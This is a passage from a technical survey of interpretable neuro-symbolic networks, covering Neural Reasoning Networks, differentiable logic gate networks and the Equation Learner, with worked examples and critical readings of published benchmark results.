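In *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2022) narrowed the search by asking the user for a template, a rule with blanks in it. For example, a template for family relations might be "x is the uncle of z if x is the P of y and y is the Q of z". If the database lists brothers, parents and spouses, training should replace P with "brother" and Q with "parent".

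Each blank is a neuron that computes a weighted sum over all candidate relations. At first, "brother", "parent" and "spouse" may all contribute. If training goes well, one relation ends up with most of the weight for each blank, and a person can read the rule.

The AND and OR neurons satisfy Riegel and colleagues' constraints, which keep an AND behaving as an AND. Sen and colleagues found a way to train them by ordinary gradient descent. The constraints are linear inequalities, so the permitted weights and biases form a region with flat sides. Every point in the region is a weighted average of its corners, plus some movement in any directions where the region is unbounded. Training adjusts the proportions in the average and the amount of movement, instead of adjusting the neuron's weights and biases directly, so they always stay within the region.

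On standard tests of filling in missing facts, the learned rules had a mean reciprocal rank 4–16% higher than that of the best earlier rule-based method. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. The user still has to decide how many conditions a rule has and how they connect, and the method works on relations between objects, not on columns of measurements.

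### AND and OR without the constraints

*Neural Reasoning Networks*, by Stephen Carrow and colleagues at IBM, describes a network that learns rules from a table without a template. Three of the team had also worked on Logical Neural Networks. The leaves of a Neural Reasoning Network (NRN) are conditions such as "median income is above 5", and the layers above them are made of AND and OR nodes. An NRN is simpler than a Logical Neural Network because each node has a single truth value instead of two bounds, the computation runs only upwards, and the rules have no variables.

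The nodes use weighted Łukasiewicz logic with one change, which lets a negative weight stand for NOT:

AND = f(β − Σ |wⱼ|(1 − zⱼ))

OR = f(1 − β + Σ |wⱼ|zⱼ)

Here f limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, and zⱼ is the input xⱼ if the weight wⱼ is positive and 1 − xⱼ otherwise. With a weight of −1, for example, "the bearing is greased" at 0.6 enters the formula as "the bearing is not greased" at 0.4. Training can therefore negate a condition by moving its weight through zero, without extra parameters or NOT nodes. The size of the weight determines how much the condition counts.

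Carrow and colleagues usually fix β at 1 and let the weights take any value. This makes training easier, but it gives up the constraints that protected the meaning of the nodes. With β at 1, the formulas before the cut-off become:

AND = 1 − Σ|wⱼ| + Σ|wⱼ|zⱼ

OR = Σ|wⱼ|zⱼ

The only difference is the constant 1 − Σ|wⱼ|. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, AND and OR are the same function. With two weights of 0.5, both compute the average of their inputs. If the weights add up to less than 1, the AND is easier to satisfy than the OR, as a node with two weights of 0.3 illustrates:

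| Inputs | Output if labelled AND | Output if labelled OR |
|---|---|---|
| both false | 0.4 | 0 |
| one true | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| both true | 1 | 0.6 |

When the weights are close to 1, the labels mean what a reader would expect, but nothing in the design keeps the weights there.

### How training chooses the conditions

Before training, the user sets the number of layers, nodes per layer and inputs per node. The program then connects the nodes at random. In the published experiments, networks had 1 to 6 layers with 2 to 30 nodes each, and each node in the first layer had 2 to 12 inputs.

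Gradient descent adjusts the weights, as in other neural networks. A multi-armed bandit algorithm runs alongside it, repeatedly choosing between features (columns of the table) whose value is uncertain. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid out and those still untried.

The bandit begins with a score for how strongly each feature is related to the outcome by itself. A feature that matters only in combination with another one therefore starts with a low score. Whenever the network reaches a new lowest loss, the program rewards the features that have large weights. In the simplest version, a feature's reward is the sum of its large weights in the first layer. A slower version rewards features in rules that predict well on their own.

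If the loss stops improving for a set number of passes through the data, the program changes the network in three steps:

1. It removes the leaves with the smallest weights.
2. The bandit picks new features, with a lower chance of picking those the network already uses.
3. The new features fill the empty places, and gradient descent resumes.

If the bandit picks a feature that is already in the network, the new leaf starts with a weight of the opposite sign. The network can then combine "income is above 3" with "income is not above 5" to describe a range. The program can wait longer between changes as training goes on, which gives good rules time to stabilize. The changes affect only the leaves, so the number of nodes and layers stays as the user set it. Carrow and colleagues list this limited flexibility among the weaknesses of their method.

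The cut-off values, such as the 5 in "income is above 5", mostly come from decision trees. Before training, a separate program can fit a set of small trees to the data and use their splits to turn each number into yes-or-no conditions. This step is optional, but the tuning process selected it for all 22 datasets tested. The network therefore learns how to combine conditions that the trees have already found.

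### Explaining one prediction

An NRN can produce an explanation in words for each prediction. The program starts at the top of the network with the output as its target. For each input to a node, it calculates how high the value needs to be for the node to reach the target, assuming the other inputs stay the same:

OR: needed value = (target − contributions of the other inputs) / |w|

AND: needed value = 1 − (1 − target − shortfalls of the other inputs) / |w|

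A contribution is |w|z and a shortfall is |w|(1 − z). The program limits the needed value to between 0 and 1. If the input reaches its needed value, the program keeps the input and uses the needed value as the target for the node below. Otherwise, it drops that branch.

For example, a network might predict whether a bearing is failing, with β and the sizes of all the weights set to 1. Its top node is an OR with two branches, "hot and vibrating" and "noisy and not greased". For one bearing, "hot" is 0.9, "vibrating" is 0.8, "noisy" is 0.3 and "greased" is 0.6. The first branch gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The second gives 1 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.3, which the cut-off raises to 0. The OR adds the branches, so the network outputs 0.7.

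| Part of the network | Value | Needed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot and vibrating | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | keep |
| – hot | 0.9 | 1 − (1 − 0.7 − 0.2) = 0.9 | keep |
| – vibrating | 0.8 | 1 − (1 − 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.8 | keep |
| noisy and not greased | 0 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | keep for now |
| – noisy | 0.3 | 1 − (1 − 0 − 0.6) = 0.6 | drop |
| – not greased | 0.4 | 1 − (1 − 0 − 0.7) = 0.7 | drop |

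The branch "noisy and not greased" passes at first because the other branch already supplies the whole output, so this one's needed value is only 0. But neither of its inputs reaches its own needed value, so the whole branch is dropped. The explanation is "hot is at least 0.9 and vibrating is at least 0.8". The rule is reliable in this case, since any bearing that meets both conditions scores at least 0.7, however noisy or well greased it is.

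The explanation is not always a reliable rule, because the algorithm lowers each input's threshold as if the other inputs stayed fixed, then reports all the lowered thresholds together. For example, if an OR has two inputs of 0.7, they add up to 1.4, which the cut-off reduces to 1. Each input needs to be only 0.3, because the other supplies 0.7, so the algorithm reports that both are at least 0.3. But two inputs of 0.3 give a score of only 0.6. Yes-or-no leaves avoid this problem, because they can reach a threshold above 0 only by being true.

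Weights other than 1 cause another problem. The published pseudocode multiplies an input's value by the size of its weight before comparing it with the needed value, but the formula for the needed value has already divided by the weight. An input with a value of 0.9, a needed value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 would count as 0.45 and disappear from the explanation. If the released software works the same way, its explanations can leave out conditions that contributed to the prediction.

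The raw explanation of a larger network is a long nest of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, so a second program simplifies it. It first uses De Morgan's laws, such as "not (x and y)" being the same as "not x or not y", to move every NOT down to the leaves, where "not above 5" becomes "at most 5". These laws hold exactly for the NRN formulas, whatever the weights. The program then merges ANDs inside ANDs and ORs inside ORs, and shortens "above 3 and above 5" to "above 5". Finally, it discards the alternatives that are false for the case being explained and joins the rest with AND.

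This last step makes the explanation easy to read but loses information. Suppose a network predicts a high price if income is high and the house is near the coast, or if the rooms are large. For a house that meets all three conditions, the explanation lists all three, joined by AND. A reader could easily conclude that the prediction depends on income, when the large rooms alone would have been enough.

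Carrow and colleagues print two explanations from a network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above the median. One is for a district with high prices and the other for a district with low prices. Each has eight conditions, one for every feature in the dataset. For example, the district with high prices has a median income "between 5.349 and 6.091" and more than six rooms per house on average. Two of the conditions, on the number of bedrooms and the number of people per household, are identical in both explanations. They are true of both districts, so they do not help a reader understand why the predictions differ.

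### Results on 22 datasets

The team tested NRNs on 22 public classification datasets with 2,554 to 940,160 rows and 5 to 54 features. They trained on at most 10,000 rows, tried about 400 settings for each method, then used the best setting to train with five random seeds. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They divided each score by that of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

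| Method | Average score | NRN's wins, losses and ties | Parameters | Seconds per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Reasoning Network | 0.980 | – | 1,000 | 114 |
| Neural additive model | 1.028 | 0, 20, 2 | 861,000 | 189 |
| CoFrNet | 0.991 | 4, 9, 9 | 37,000 | 213 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.865 | 12, 2, 8 | 62,000 | 174 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 5, 12, 5 | – | 37 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.993 | 7, 9, 6 | – | 21 |
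| XGBoost | 0.979 | 5, 11, 6 | – | 10 |

A neural additive model trains a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs, so a person can plot each feature's effect as a curve. CoFrNet is another interpretable network, based on continued fractions. XGBoost is a popular program for training gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

The NRN's clearest advantage is its small size. With about 1,000 parameters, it came within 2% of a random forest on average. It also did better than Boolean Rule Column Generation, a non-neural rule learner, with 18 wins, 4 ties and no losses. Logic gate networks did worse than the NRN, scoring no better than chance on all but one random seed.

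Carrow and colleagues report "43% faster training" for the NRN, but only relative to the average of the neural additive model and CoFrNet. A random forest trained three times as fast as an NRN and XGBoost eleven times as fast, without the graphics card that the NRN used. At the average speed, tuning with 400 training runs takes nearly 13 hours for an NRN and about one hour for XGBoost.

### Is the accuracy really "statistically similar"?

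The paper concludes that NRNs perform about as well as the tree methods and the neural additive model, because a Mann-Whitney test found no significant difference. For the neural additive model, the p-value was 0.130, meaning a difference at least this large would arise 13% of the time if the methods were equally good. However, the NRN did worse than the neural additive model on 20 datasets, tied on two and won on none.

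The scores for each dataset in the paper's appendix confirm the losses. The neural additive model is ahead of the NRN on 21 of the 22 datasets. The table lists the two closest results as ties: the NRN leads by 0.003 on one and trails by 0.005 on the other.

Both results are possible because the Mann-Whitney test doesn't take into account which scores belong to the same dataset. It ranks all 44 scores together, 22 from each method, and checks whether one method tends to rank higher. Suppose method A scores 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on three datasets, and method B scores 0.62, 0.77 and 0.92. B scores higher on all three, but the two methods alternate in the combined ranking because scores differ much more between datasets than between methods.

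A paired test compares the methods on each dataset separately. The simplest, the sign test, counts wins and losses. If the NRN and the neural additive model were equally good, a 20–0 result in either direction would have a probability of about 0.000002. The neural additive model is therefore more accurate on this benchmark, by about 5% on average.

The reported p-value is also hard to reproduce. The Mann-Whitney test gives about 0.005, which is significant, when applied to the scores in the appendix. The team may have used the raw scores, which vary more between datasets than the scores divided by the random forest's, but the paper does not specify this.

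The evidence on tree methods is less clear. The NRN was more accurate than the random forest on 5 datasets and less accurate on 12 (sign test, p of about 0.14). With only 22 datasets, this is compatible with either equal accuracy or a modest disadvantage for the NRN. Its results ranged from 15% below the random forest on one dataset to 11% above it on another, so the average does not reliably predict how the two will compare on a particular dataset.

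XGBoost's average of 0.979 is about equal to the NRN's only because XGBoost scores 0.679 and 0.718 on two datasets. The random forest and the other gradient-boosted trees don't score unusually low on those two, so XGBoost's training or tuning probably failed there. On the other 20 datasets, XGBoost averages 1.007 and the NRN 0.976.

Carrow and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found tree methods ahead of neural networks on tables like these. They suggest that their results differ because they tuned the neural methods more thoroughly and used a different score. They also point out that they tested only classification of tables. It is unknown whether NRNs would work for predicting quantities, or for images and text.

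### Weighted sums and exact rules

More recent comparisons of rule learners don't include NRNs, so the evidence on their accuracy still comes from the team that designed them. But work on similar networks is relevant to whether a network can be accurate and still consist of real ANDs and ORs.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with a layer of AND nodes below a layer of OR nodes. As in an NRN, a negative weight means NOT. During training, the size of a weight is the estimated probability that a condition belongs in the rule. After training, the program rounds every rule weight to −1, 0 or 1 and removes the conditions that do not help. Each condition is then either in the rule or not, so AND and OR have their usual meaning again.

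They compared this design with the Rule-based Representation Learner, which also learns AND and OR rules but makes its final decision by adding up a weight for each rule. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network | Rule-based Representation Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 with 8 rules | 100 with 314 rules |
| Chess endgames | 99.3 with 9 rules | 99.5 with 462 rules |
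| Kidney disease | 98.1 with 7 rules | 98.9 with 35 rules |
| Income above $50,000 | 65.4 with 69 rules | 80.3 with 2,855 rules |

The Neural Logic Network found exactly eight rules for tic-tac-toe, one for each winning line. Where short rules exist, the strict design finds them with almost no loss of accuracy. For income, which does not follow a few short rules, it falls 15 points behind. The learned rules also may not be the only correct ones. In an early experiment, a network with perfect accuracy found the three rows and three columns, but its rule for each diagonal was that crosses win if the diagonal has no noughts, which works just as well on finished boards.

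*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) goes further by training networks towards weights of −1, 0 and 1, which allow a Łukasiewicz neuron to be exactly an AND or an OR. On a small artificial problem, the best run produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was right in 97.2% of cases, but the same training method averaged 71.4% over ten runs. The formula from the best run was the only one in the experiments on real and benchmark data that could be read off without approximation. On the other five datasets, the best of three training methods averaged between 60% and 70%.

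Weighted sums seem to account for much of the accuracy of rule learners. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) generated rules at random and trained only the rules' weights. This was more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. They then built FLARE, which learns short rules and adds up the points that each rule gives to each class. On 42 datasets, it performed about as well as random forests and about one point below well-tuned boosted trees. To follow a FLARE decision, a person has to add up points from many rules, some for the outcome and some against it.

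An NRN's OR node also computes a weighted sum, despite its label, so some of the NRN's accuracy may have the same source. The result with random rules makes it less certain that the bandit is needed. Carrow and colleagues found that the bandit's settings were among those that affected accuracy most, but this doesn't show whether the bandit works better than choosing features at random.

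## Learning which operation each node performs: logic gates and equations

Training a Neural Reasoning Network selects the inputs to fixed AND and OR nodes, whereas training a differentiable logic gate network selects the operation at each node. The wiring between the nodes is set at random beforehand and stays fixed. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design mainly for speed. Computer chips are built from logic gates, so they can run such a network directly, without the millions of multiplications that an ordinary network needs.

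### Sixteen possible gates

Each node has two inputs, a and b. When each is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), there are four combinations, and a gate assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (one or the other but not both) and "if a then b". Six of the 16 ignore at least one input: the two that always output 0 or always output 1, and the four that output a, b, "not a" or "not b".

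For training, every gate also needs a version that accepts numbers between 0 and 1. Petersen and colleagues chose product logic.

| Gate | Real-valued version | Output for a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab | 0.82 |
| NOT a | 1 − a | 0.1 |

A node stores 16 scores, one per gate. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores w into probabilities that add up to 1:

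pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ)

During training the node computes all 16 gates and outputs their average, weighted by these probabilities.

### One node, from training to conversion

Suppose a node has a probability of 0.4 for AND, 0.35 for OR, 0.25 for XOR and almost 0 for the other 13 gates. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, it outputs 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.696.

The effect of a gate's score on this output is the gate's probability times the difference between the gate's output and the node's output. For OR, this is 0.35 × (0.98 − 0.696), or about 0.10. For XOR it is about −0.11, and for AND only 0.01. If a higher output would reduce the loss, the training step raises OR's score, lowers XOR's and hardly changes AND's. Over many examples, one gate usually ends up with most of the probability.

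After training, the program keeps the most probable gate at each node and throws the other 15 away. If training stopped at the probabilities above, the node would become an AND:

| Inputs | Mixture | After conversion to AND |
|---|---|---|
| both false | 0 | 0 |
| one true | 0.6 | 0 |
| both true | 0.75 | 1 |

With one true input, OR and XOR both give 1, and their combined probability is higher than AND's. The mixture therefore outputs 0.6, but the converted node keeps only AND and returns 0. Later nodes that were trained on 0.6 now receive 0. If training had continued until OR reached a probability of 0.98, conversion would have changed the node's output by at most 0.02.

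The converted network has no weights, and four bits are enough to record which gate each node uses. The output nodes are divided equally among the classes, so with 1,000 output nodes and ten classes, each class gets 100. To classify an image, the network picks the class whose nodes output the most 1s. Each gate computes an exact logical function, but the classification depends on counts across all the output nodes, so tracing one of them back to the image explains only that node's contribution.

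### What the first networks achieved

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network of 384,000 logic gates classified 98.47% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for an ordinary neural network with 22.6 million parameters. A smaller network of 48,000 gates scored 97.69% and processed 1.6 million images per second on one processor core.

The design also worked on a table of census data. It predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 with 84.8% accuracy, against 84.9% for an ordinary neural network. This suggests that logic gate networks scored poorly in the comparison with Neural Reasoning Networks because of a problem with their training there, rather than a general weakness on tables.

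CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. The largest network, with 5.12 million gates, reached 62.14% accuracy, while the best ordinary network without image-specific layers reached 74.3%. Petersen and colleagues examined which gates a four-layer CIFAR-10 network had learned. XOR and its negation were the most common in the last layer, and "if a then b", the form in which experts usually write rules, was rare in every layer.

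### The discretization gap

The discretization gap is the accuracy a network loses at conversion. In Petersen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the gap was less than 0.1% because most nodes had settled on one gate. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of about 3% on CIFAR-10 and larger gaps in deeper networks. In the paper's 12-layer network, 49.81% of the nodes were about as far from settling on one gate after training as newly initialized nodes are.

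*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) describes work by Kim that divides the gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture with a single gate, as in the example above. The computation gap comes from running the gates on 0s and 1s instead of the numbers in between. For instance, in product logic 0.6 AND 0.7 is 0.42, which rounds to false, although both inputs round to true.

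How much the gap matters for interpretability depends on which version people use. If they run the converted circuit, an explanation based on its gates is faithful, because those gates compute the output. The gap then only reduces accuracy. If they run the unconverted network but explain it to users with the converted gates, the gap measures how often that explanation is wrong.

#### Training with single gates

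Most of the recent remedies expose the network to single gates before training ends. Yousefi and colleagues add random noise to the 16 scores at each step and use only the gate with the highest noisy score. With the Gumbel noise they chose, the example node would act as AND in 40% of steps, OR in 35% and XOR in 25%. Choosing a single gate has no gradient, so training uses the gradient of the mixture instead, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. The method cut the gap by 98%, left no undecided nodes, and reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster. But even with the gap nearly closed, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy across their noise settings was only 57.8%.

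*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) converts the network one layer at a time during training. When the first layer's choices stop changing, the program fixes its gates, and the later layers keep learning with true 0s and 1s as inputs. This gave higher accuracy than Gumbel noise in the paper's tests. The gap shrank with each additional layer converted early, but converting every layer early reduced the final accuracy, probably because too little of the network could still learn.

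The exact schedule for fixing the nodes' gates may not matter much. In one of Gerlach's CIFAR-10 tests, a network converted only at the end of training scored 64.6%. Switching all the nodes to their most probable gates two-thirds of the way through training gave 66.4%, and a more elaborate method that fixes each node when doing so is likely to lower the loss gave 66.3%.

In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the most probable gate in every forward computation and the mixture of gates only for the gradient. The circuit is therefore the same in training and in use, so there is no gap between the two to measure.

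An and colleagues also changed the wiring. In a randomly wired network, an early gate influences almost every output, and the corrections it receives from different outputs during training fade or cancel out. They instead give each gate one input from the gate in the same position in the previous layer and one directly from the image. Accuracy then kept rising up to 150 layers on three image datasets, whereas randomly wired networks levelled off or got worse. The deeper networks also use more gates. The new wiring also makes the network easier to inspect, because each output is the end of a single chain in which every step combines the previous result with one piece of the input.

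#### Changing the menu of gates

A two-input gate is fully described by its four outputs, so a node doesn't need 16 scores. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attribute both the discretization errors and the fading gradients to those scores. They represent each gate by its four outputs instead, which takes a quarter as many parameters and 8.5 times fewer training steps.

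*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that removing the constant gates 0 and 1 makes the gap much smaller and prevents a loss of accuracy in networks with more than four layers. A constant gate discards all information from its inputs, and the lost information adds up with depth. Petersen and colleagues had found in 2022 that the full set of 16 gates always worked better than a reduced set, but their networks had only four to eight layers and fixed connections.

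#### Why confident nodes are not enough

Gerlach proved that a network may not be safe to convert even when every node clearly favors one gate. Suppose 100 nodes each have a probability of 0.97 for the constant 0 and 0.03 for the constant 1, and the correct sum of their outputs is 3. The mixture gives exactly 100 × 0.03 = 3. Conversion turns every node into the constant 0, so the sum becomes 0. Each node's output changes by only 0.03, but the changes are all in the same direction, so they add up. The best conversion would set any three nodes to 1, but a node's own probabilities don't show whether it should be one of the three.

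The example is artificial, and removing the constant gates would rule it out. But Gerlach also fixed individual gates in trained networks and measured the change in loss. This change correlated only weakly with how undecided the node was, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer. A gradient-based estimate predicted the change better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.99. So a designer who wants to know how much conversion worsens performance has to run the converted network on test data.

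### A logic that loses nothing at conversion

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, avoid the problem by choosing a different logic. The designer writes a formula that contains lists of options, such as "[hot, noisy] and [vibrating, not greased]", and training picks one option from each list. This example allows four possible rules. The designer decides how much to leave open, and can write out one rule in full and let training find the others. The method therefore covers the range between Logical Neural Networks and Neural Reasoning Networks.

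The formula uses Gödel logic, where AND is the minimum of its inputs, OR is the maximum, and NOT is 1 − x. The minimum of two numbers is above 0.5 exactly when both are, and the maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one is. NOT moves a number from one side of 0.5 to the other. So for any formula built from these operations, rounding the inputs and then applying ordinary logic gives the same answer as applying Gödel logic and then rounding. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 both round to true, so ordinary AND gives true, and Gödel's AND gives 0.6, which also rounds to true.

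The program also has to make sure training picks only one option from each list. It subtracts the midpoint between the two highest scores from every score, so only the highest stays positive. An S-shaped curve then turns the scores into weights, exactly one of which is above 0.5.

The minimum and maximum operations that make this guarantee possible send corrections to only one input, so training easily gets stuck. Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to the scores to help it escape. The guarantee is only that the extracted rule and the network give the same rounded answers, so the rule can still be wrong.

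#### The tic-tac-toe test

To compare methods, Bizzaro and Daniele replaced each X on finished tic-tac-toe boards with a handwritten 0, each O with a handwritten 1 and each empty square with a handwritten 2. The only label was whether X had won. An ordinary image network turned each digit into three numbers, and a logical network combined the numbers from all nine squares. The two networks trained together, without labels for the individual digits. After training, the researchers checked which digit each of the three outputs responded to, named the outputs accordingly, and tested the extracted formulas.

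| Method | F1 score of the trained network | F1 score of the extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of Hypotheses, as an OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Differentiable logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |

These are averages over 30 runs. A method that always gives the more common answer scores 0.39, so the formulas from the gate network were useless, although the network itself had learned the task. In four runs, Logic of Hypotheses found the exact rule, with one AND for each of the eight winning lines.

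The gates may not have caused the whole drop to 0.37. The formulas seem to have been scored on the true symbols on the board instead of the image network's outputs, which would explain how Logic of Hypotheses could improve after a conversion that changes nothing. If so, the gate network also lost points whenever its image network had failed to give each symbol a clean output of its own. The comparison also appears to use the original 2022 design, without the newer training methods that nearly eliminate the gap. The result is still a useful warning, because the failure was not visible in the score before conversion.

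On 12 tabular datasets, Logic of Hypotheses averaged an F1 score of 0.85. Ordinary neural networks averaged 0.89, XGBoost 0.86, and logic gate networks 0.81 even before their conversion. Logic of Hypotheses fell furthest behind the best method on the two datasets with the most classes. On one of these, with 26 letters, it scored 0.77 and the neural network scored 0.93. For problems with two classes, Bizzaro and Daniele also trained it to produce an OR of ANDs. These formulas had between 9 and 31 ANDs on average, depending on the dataset, which is short enough to print on a page.

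### Convolutional gate networks

Random wiring suits images poorly because neighbouring pixels are related. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the same small detector at every position, as is standard in image recognition. The detector is a tree of logic gates. A two-level tree takes four nearby values and computes f₃(f₁(a, b), f₂(c, d)), where training chooses the gates f₁, f₂ and f₃. Fixed OR gates then combine neighbouring results.

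Deeper networks also needed better initial scores. If the scores start at random, every node outputs a blend of 16 gates, and after a few layers all the values approach 0.5. Petersen and colleagues instead start each node with a probability of about 0.9 for the gate that passes on its first input. Information then reaches the last layer from the start of training, which replaces the pass-through gates where another gate helps. Without this initialization, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 84.99% to 76.18%.

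Wang and colleagues then let training choose the connections as well. Each node has 16 candidate combinations of a gate and two inputs. Once training has selected one, the program replaces the other 15 with new random candidates. Their detectors are single gates because trees are unnecessary when training can choose each gate's inputs.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Gates | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
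| Original (2022), largest | CIFAR-10 | 62.14% | 5.12 million | – |
| Convolutional (2024), base | CIFAR-10 | 80.17% | 16 million | 24 ns |
| Convolutional (2024), largest | CIFAR-10 | 86.29% | 61 million | – |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), largest | CIFAR-10 | 72.56% | 1.08 million | 7.08 ns |
| Convolutional (2024), large | MNIST | 99.35% | 1.27 million | – |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), medium | MNIST | 99.38% | 0.25 million | 6.48 ns |

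The times are for FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. The two teams used different chips, so their times are not directly comparable. These networks are still much faster than other designs. An earlier system as accurate as the 80.17% network took 45.6 microseconds per image, about 1,900 times as long.

The most accurate networks, the three largest CIFAR-10 networks from 2024, first pass the image through hand-designed edge and curve detectors that training does not change. Petersen and colleagues convert these detectors into gates and include them in their gate counts. Wang and colleagues describe the detectors as floating-point layers and leave the three networks out of their comparison because they do not consider those networks Boolean. Among networks that both teams accept as Boolean, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the table is 72.56%.

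Wang and colleagues' figure of "up to 47×" fewer operations also depends on how the operations are counted. It compares their small MNIST network, which is 99.31% accurate, with the large 2024 network, which scored 99.33% in their tests and has 6.2 million operations by their count. Petersen and colleagues report 1.27 million gates for their large MNIST network. By that count, Wang and colleagues' medium network is about five times smaller than the large 2024 network and slightly more accurate. The teams may have counted different versions of the network.

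Related designs now cover more than image classification. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes gate networks that learn their connections and the thresholds that turn measurements into true-or-false inputs. It also describes versions for sequences, time series and predicting quantities. The converted circuits are exact at any size, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can read one with a million gates.

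### The Equation Learner

Scientists and engineers often want a formula for a quantity, and Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert designed the Equation Learner to find one in *Extrapolation and Learning Equations* (2016). Each layer except the last computes weighted sums of its inputs and feeds them to a fixed set of functions. Some nodes return their sum unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, and others multiply two sums. The last layer only computes weighted sums. Each node's function is fixed, so training chooses operations by setting the weights of the unneeded ones to zero.

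The angular acceleration of a pendulum one metre long is −9.8 sin θ, where θ is the angle. A network with one sine node can represent this exactly if the weight into the node is 1, the weight out of it is −9.8, and all other weights are zero. A person can then read the formula off the network. If the other weights were small but not zero, the formula would have dozens of terms.

To get exact zeros, Martius and Lampert add a penalty on the size of the weights:

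loss = average squared error + λ × Σ|w|

This penalty pulls on small weights as strongly as on large ones, so it can push them all the way to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared weights would weaken as they shrink. Training has three stages. At first there is no penalty, so the network can find a reasonable fit. Then the penalty pushes the weights that the fit does not need toward zero. In the last stage, the program sets the weights near zero to exactly zero and holds them there. It also turns the penalty off so that the useful weights, which the penalty has made too small, can recover.

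#### Predicting outside the training range

A network that has found the right formula stays accurate outside the range of its training data, where an ordinary network can go badly wrong even if it fits that data well. Martius and Lampert trained the Equation Learner on one range of inputs and tested it on a wider one, using simulated pendulums and robot arms among other systems. It stayed accurate well outside the training range, while an ordinary network's errors grew quickly. It failed on a cart with a pendulum attached, because the equations of motion contain a division and the network had no node for division.

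The design doesn't ensure that training finds the right formula. Between −1 and 1, for example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01, so they would be indistinguishable by accuracy on slightly noisy data from that range. At x = 3, however, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5. The Equation Learner relies on the correct formula also being the shortest one that its functions can express, which is plausible for a pendulum but less so for a system with no simple equation.

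#### Why it often fails

Training a sine node is difficult because the loss has many local minima. If the data follow sin 5x and the node starts near sin x, small changes to the weight may only make the fit worse. The network then has to approximate the curve with other nodes, and the penalty prunes the wrong formula. Pruning can also permanently remove a weight that happens to be near zero when the last stage begins. Users therefore train many networks with different random starts and penalties, then choose one that is both accurate and sparse.

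The fixed layout also limits which formulas the network can represent exactly. The formula sin(xy²) needs one layer to compute y², a second to multiply by x and a third to take the sine, so a network with two such layers can only approximate it. Adding layers allows more formulas, but it also adds weights to prune and ways to write the same function. For example, sin x · cos x and ½ sin 2x are equal but use different nodes, and training can get stuck on a mixture of the two.

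Later versions addressed some of these problems. In 2018 Sahoo, Lampert and Martius added division. Petersen and colleagues describe a 2020 design by Chen, the Gumbel-Max Equation Learner Network, which explicitly picks the inputs to each arithmetic operation instead of relying on weights to shrink. It picks them with the same kind of noise that Yousefi and colleagues later used to pick gates.

For finding formulas in data, genetic programming has largely overtaken the Equation Learner. Genetic programming maintains a population of formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps the best. A formula can grow to any shape, so there is no layout to choose, and a separate step fits the constants. In 2021 La Cava and colleagues compared 14 methods of finding formulas on 252 problems. The methods that did best on real-world data combined genetic search with fitting of the constants or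 a similar refinement. The Equation Learner was not among the 14, so this is only indirect evidence against it. Its remaining advantage is that gradients pass through it, so it can be trained together with an image network or another neural component, which is difficult with genetic search.

### The Deep Expert Network

The Deep Expert Network uses a menu of possible operations to analyze vibration signals from bearings. These include signal-processing steps such as the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and the moving average, which smooths it. Fuzzy logic then combines the resulting features into a diagnosis. Training assigns weights to the alternative operations, and pruning reduces the network to a tree.

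The "decision route" is the path through this tree from the signal to the diagnosis. A route might smooth the signal, apply a Fourier transform, measure the strength of one frequency band, and report a fault if that strength and another feature are both high. An engineer can see which operations the network applied and in what order.

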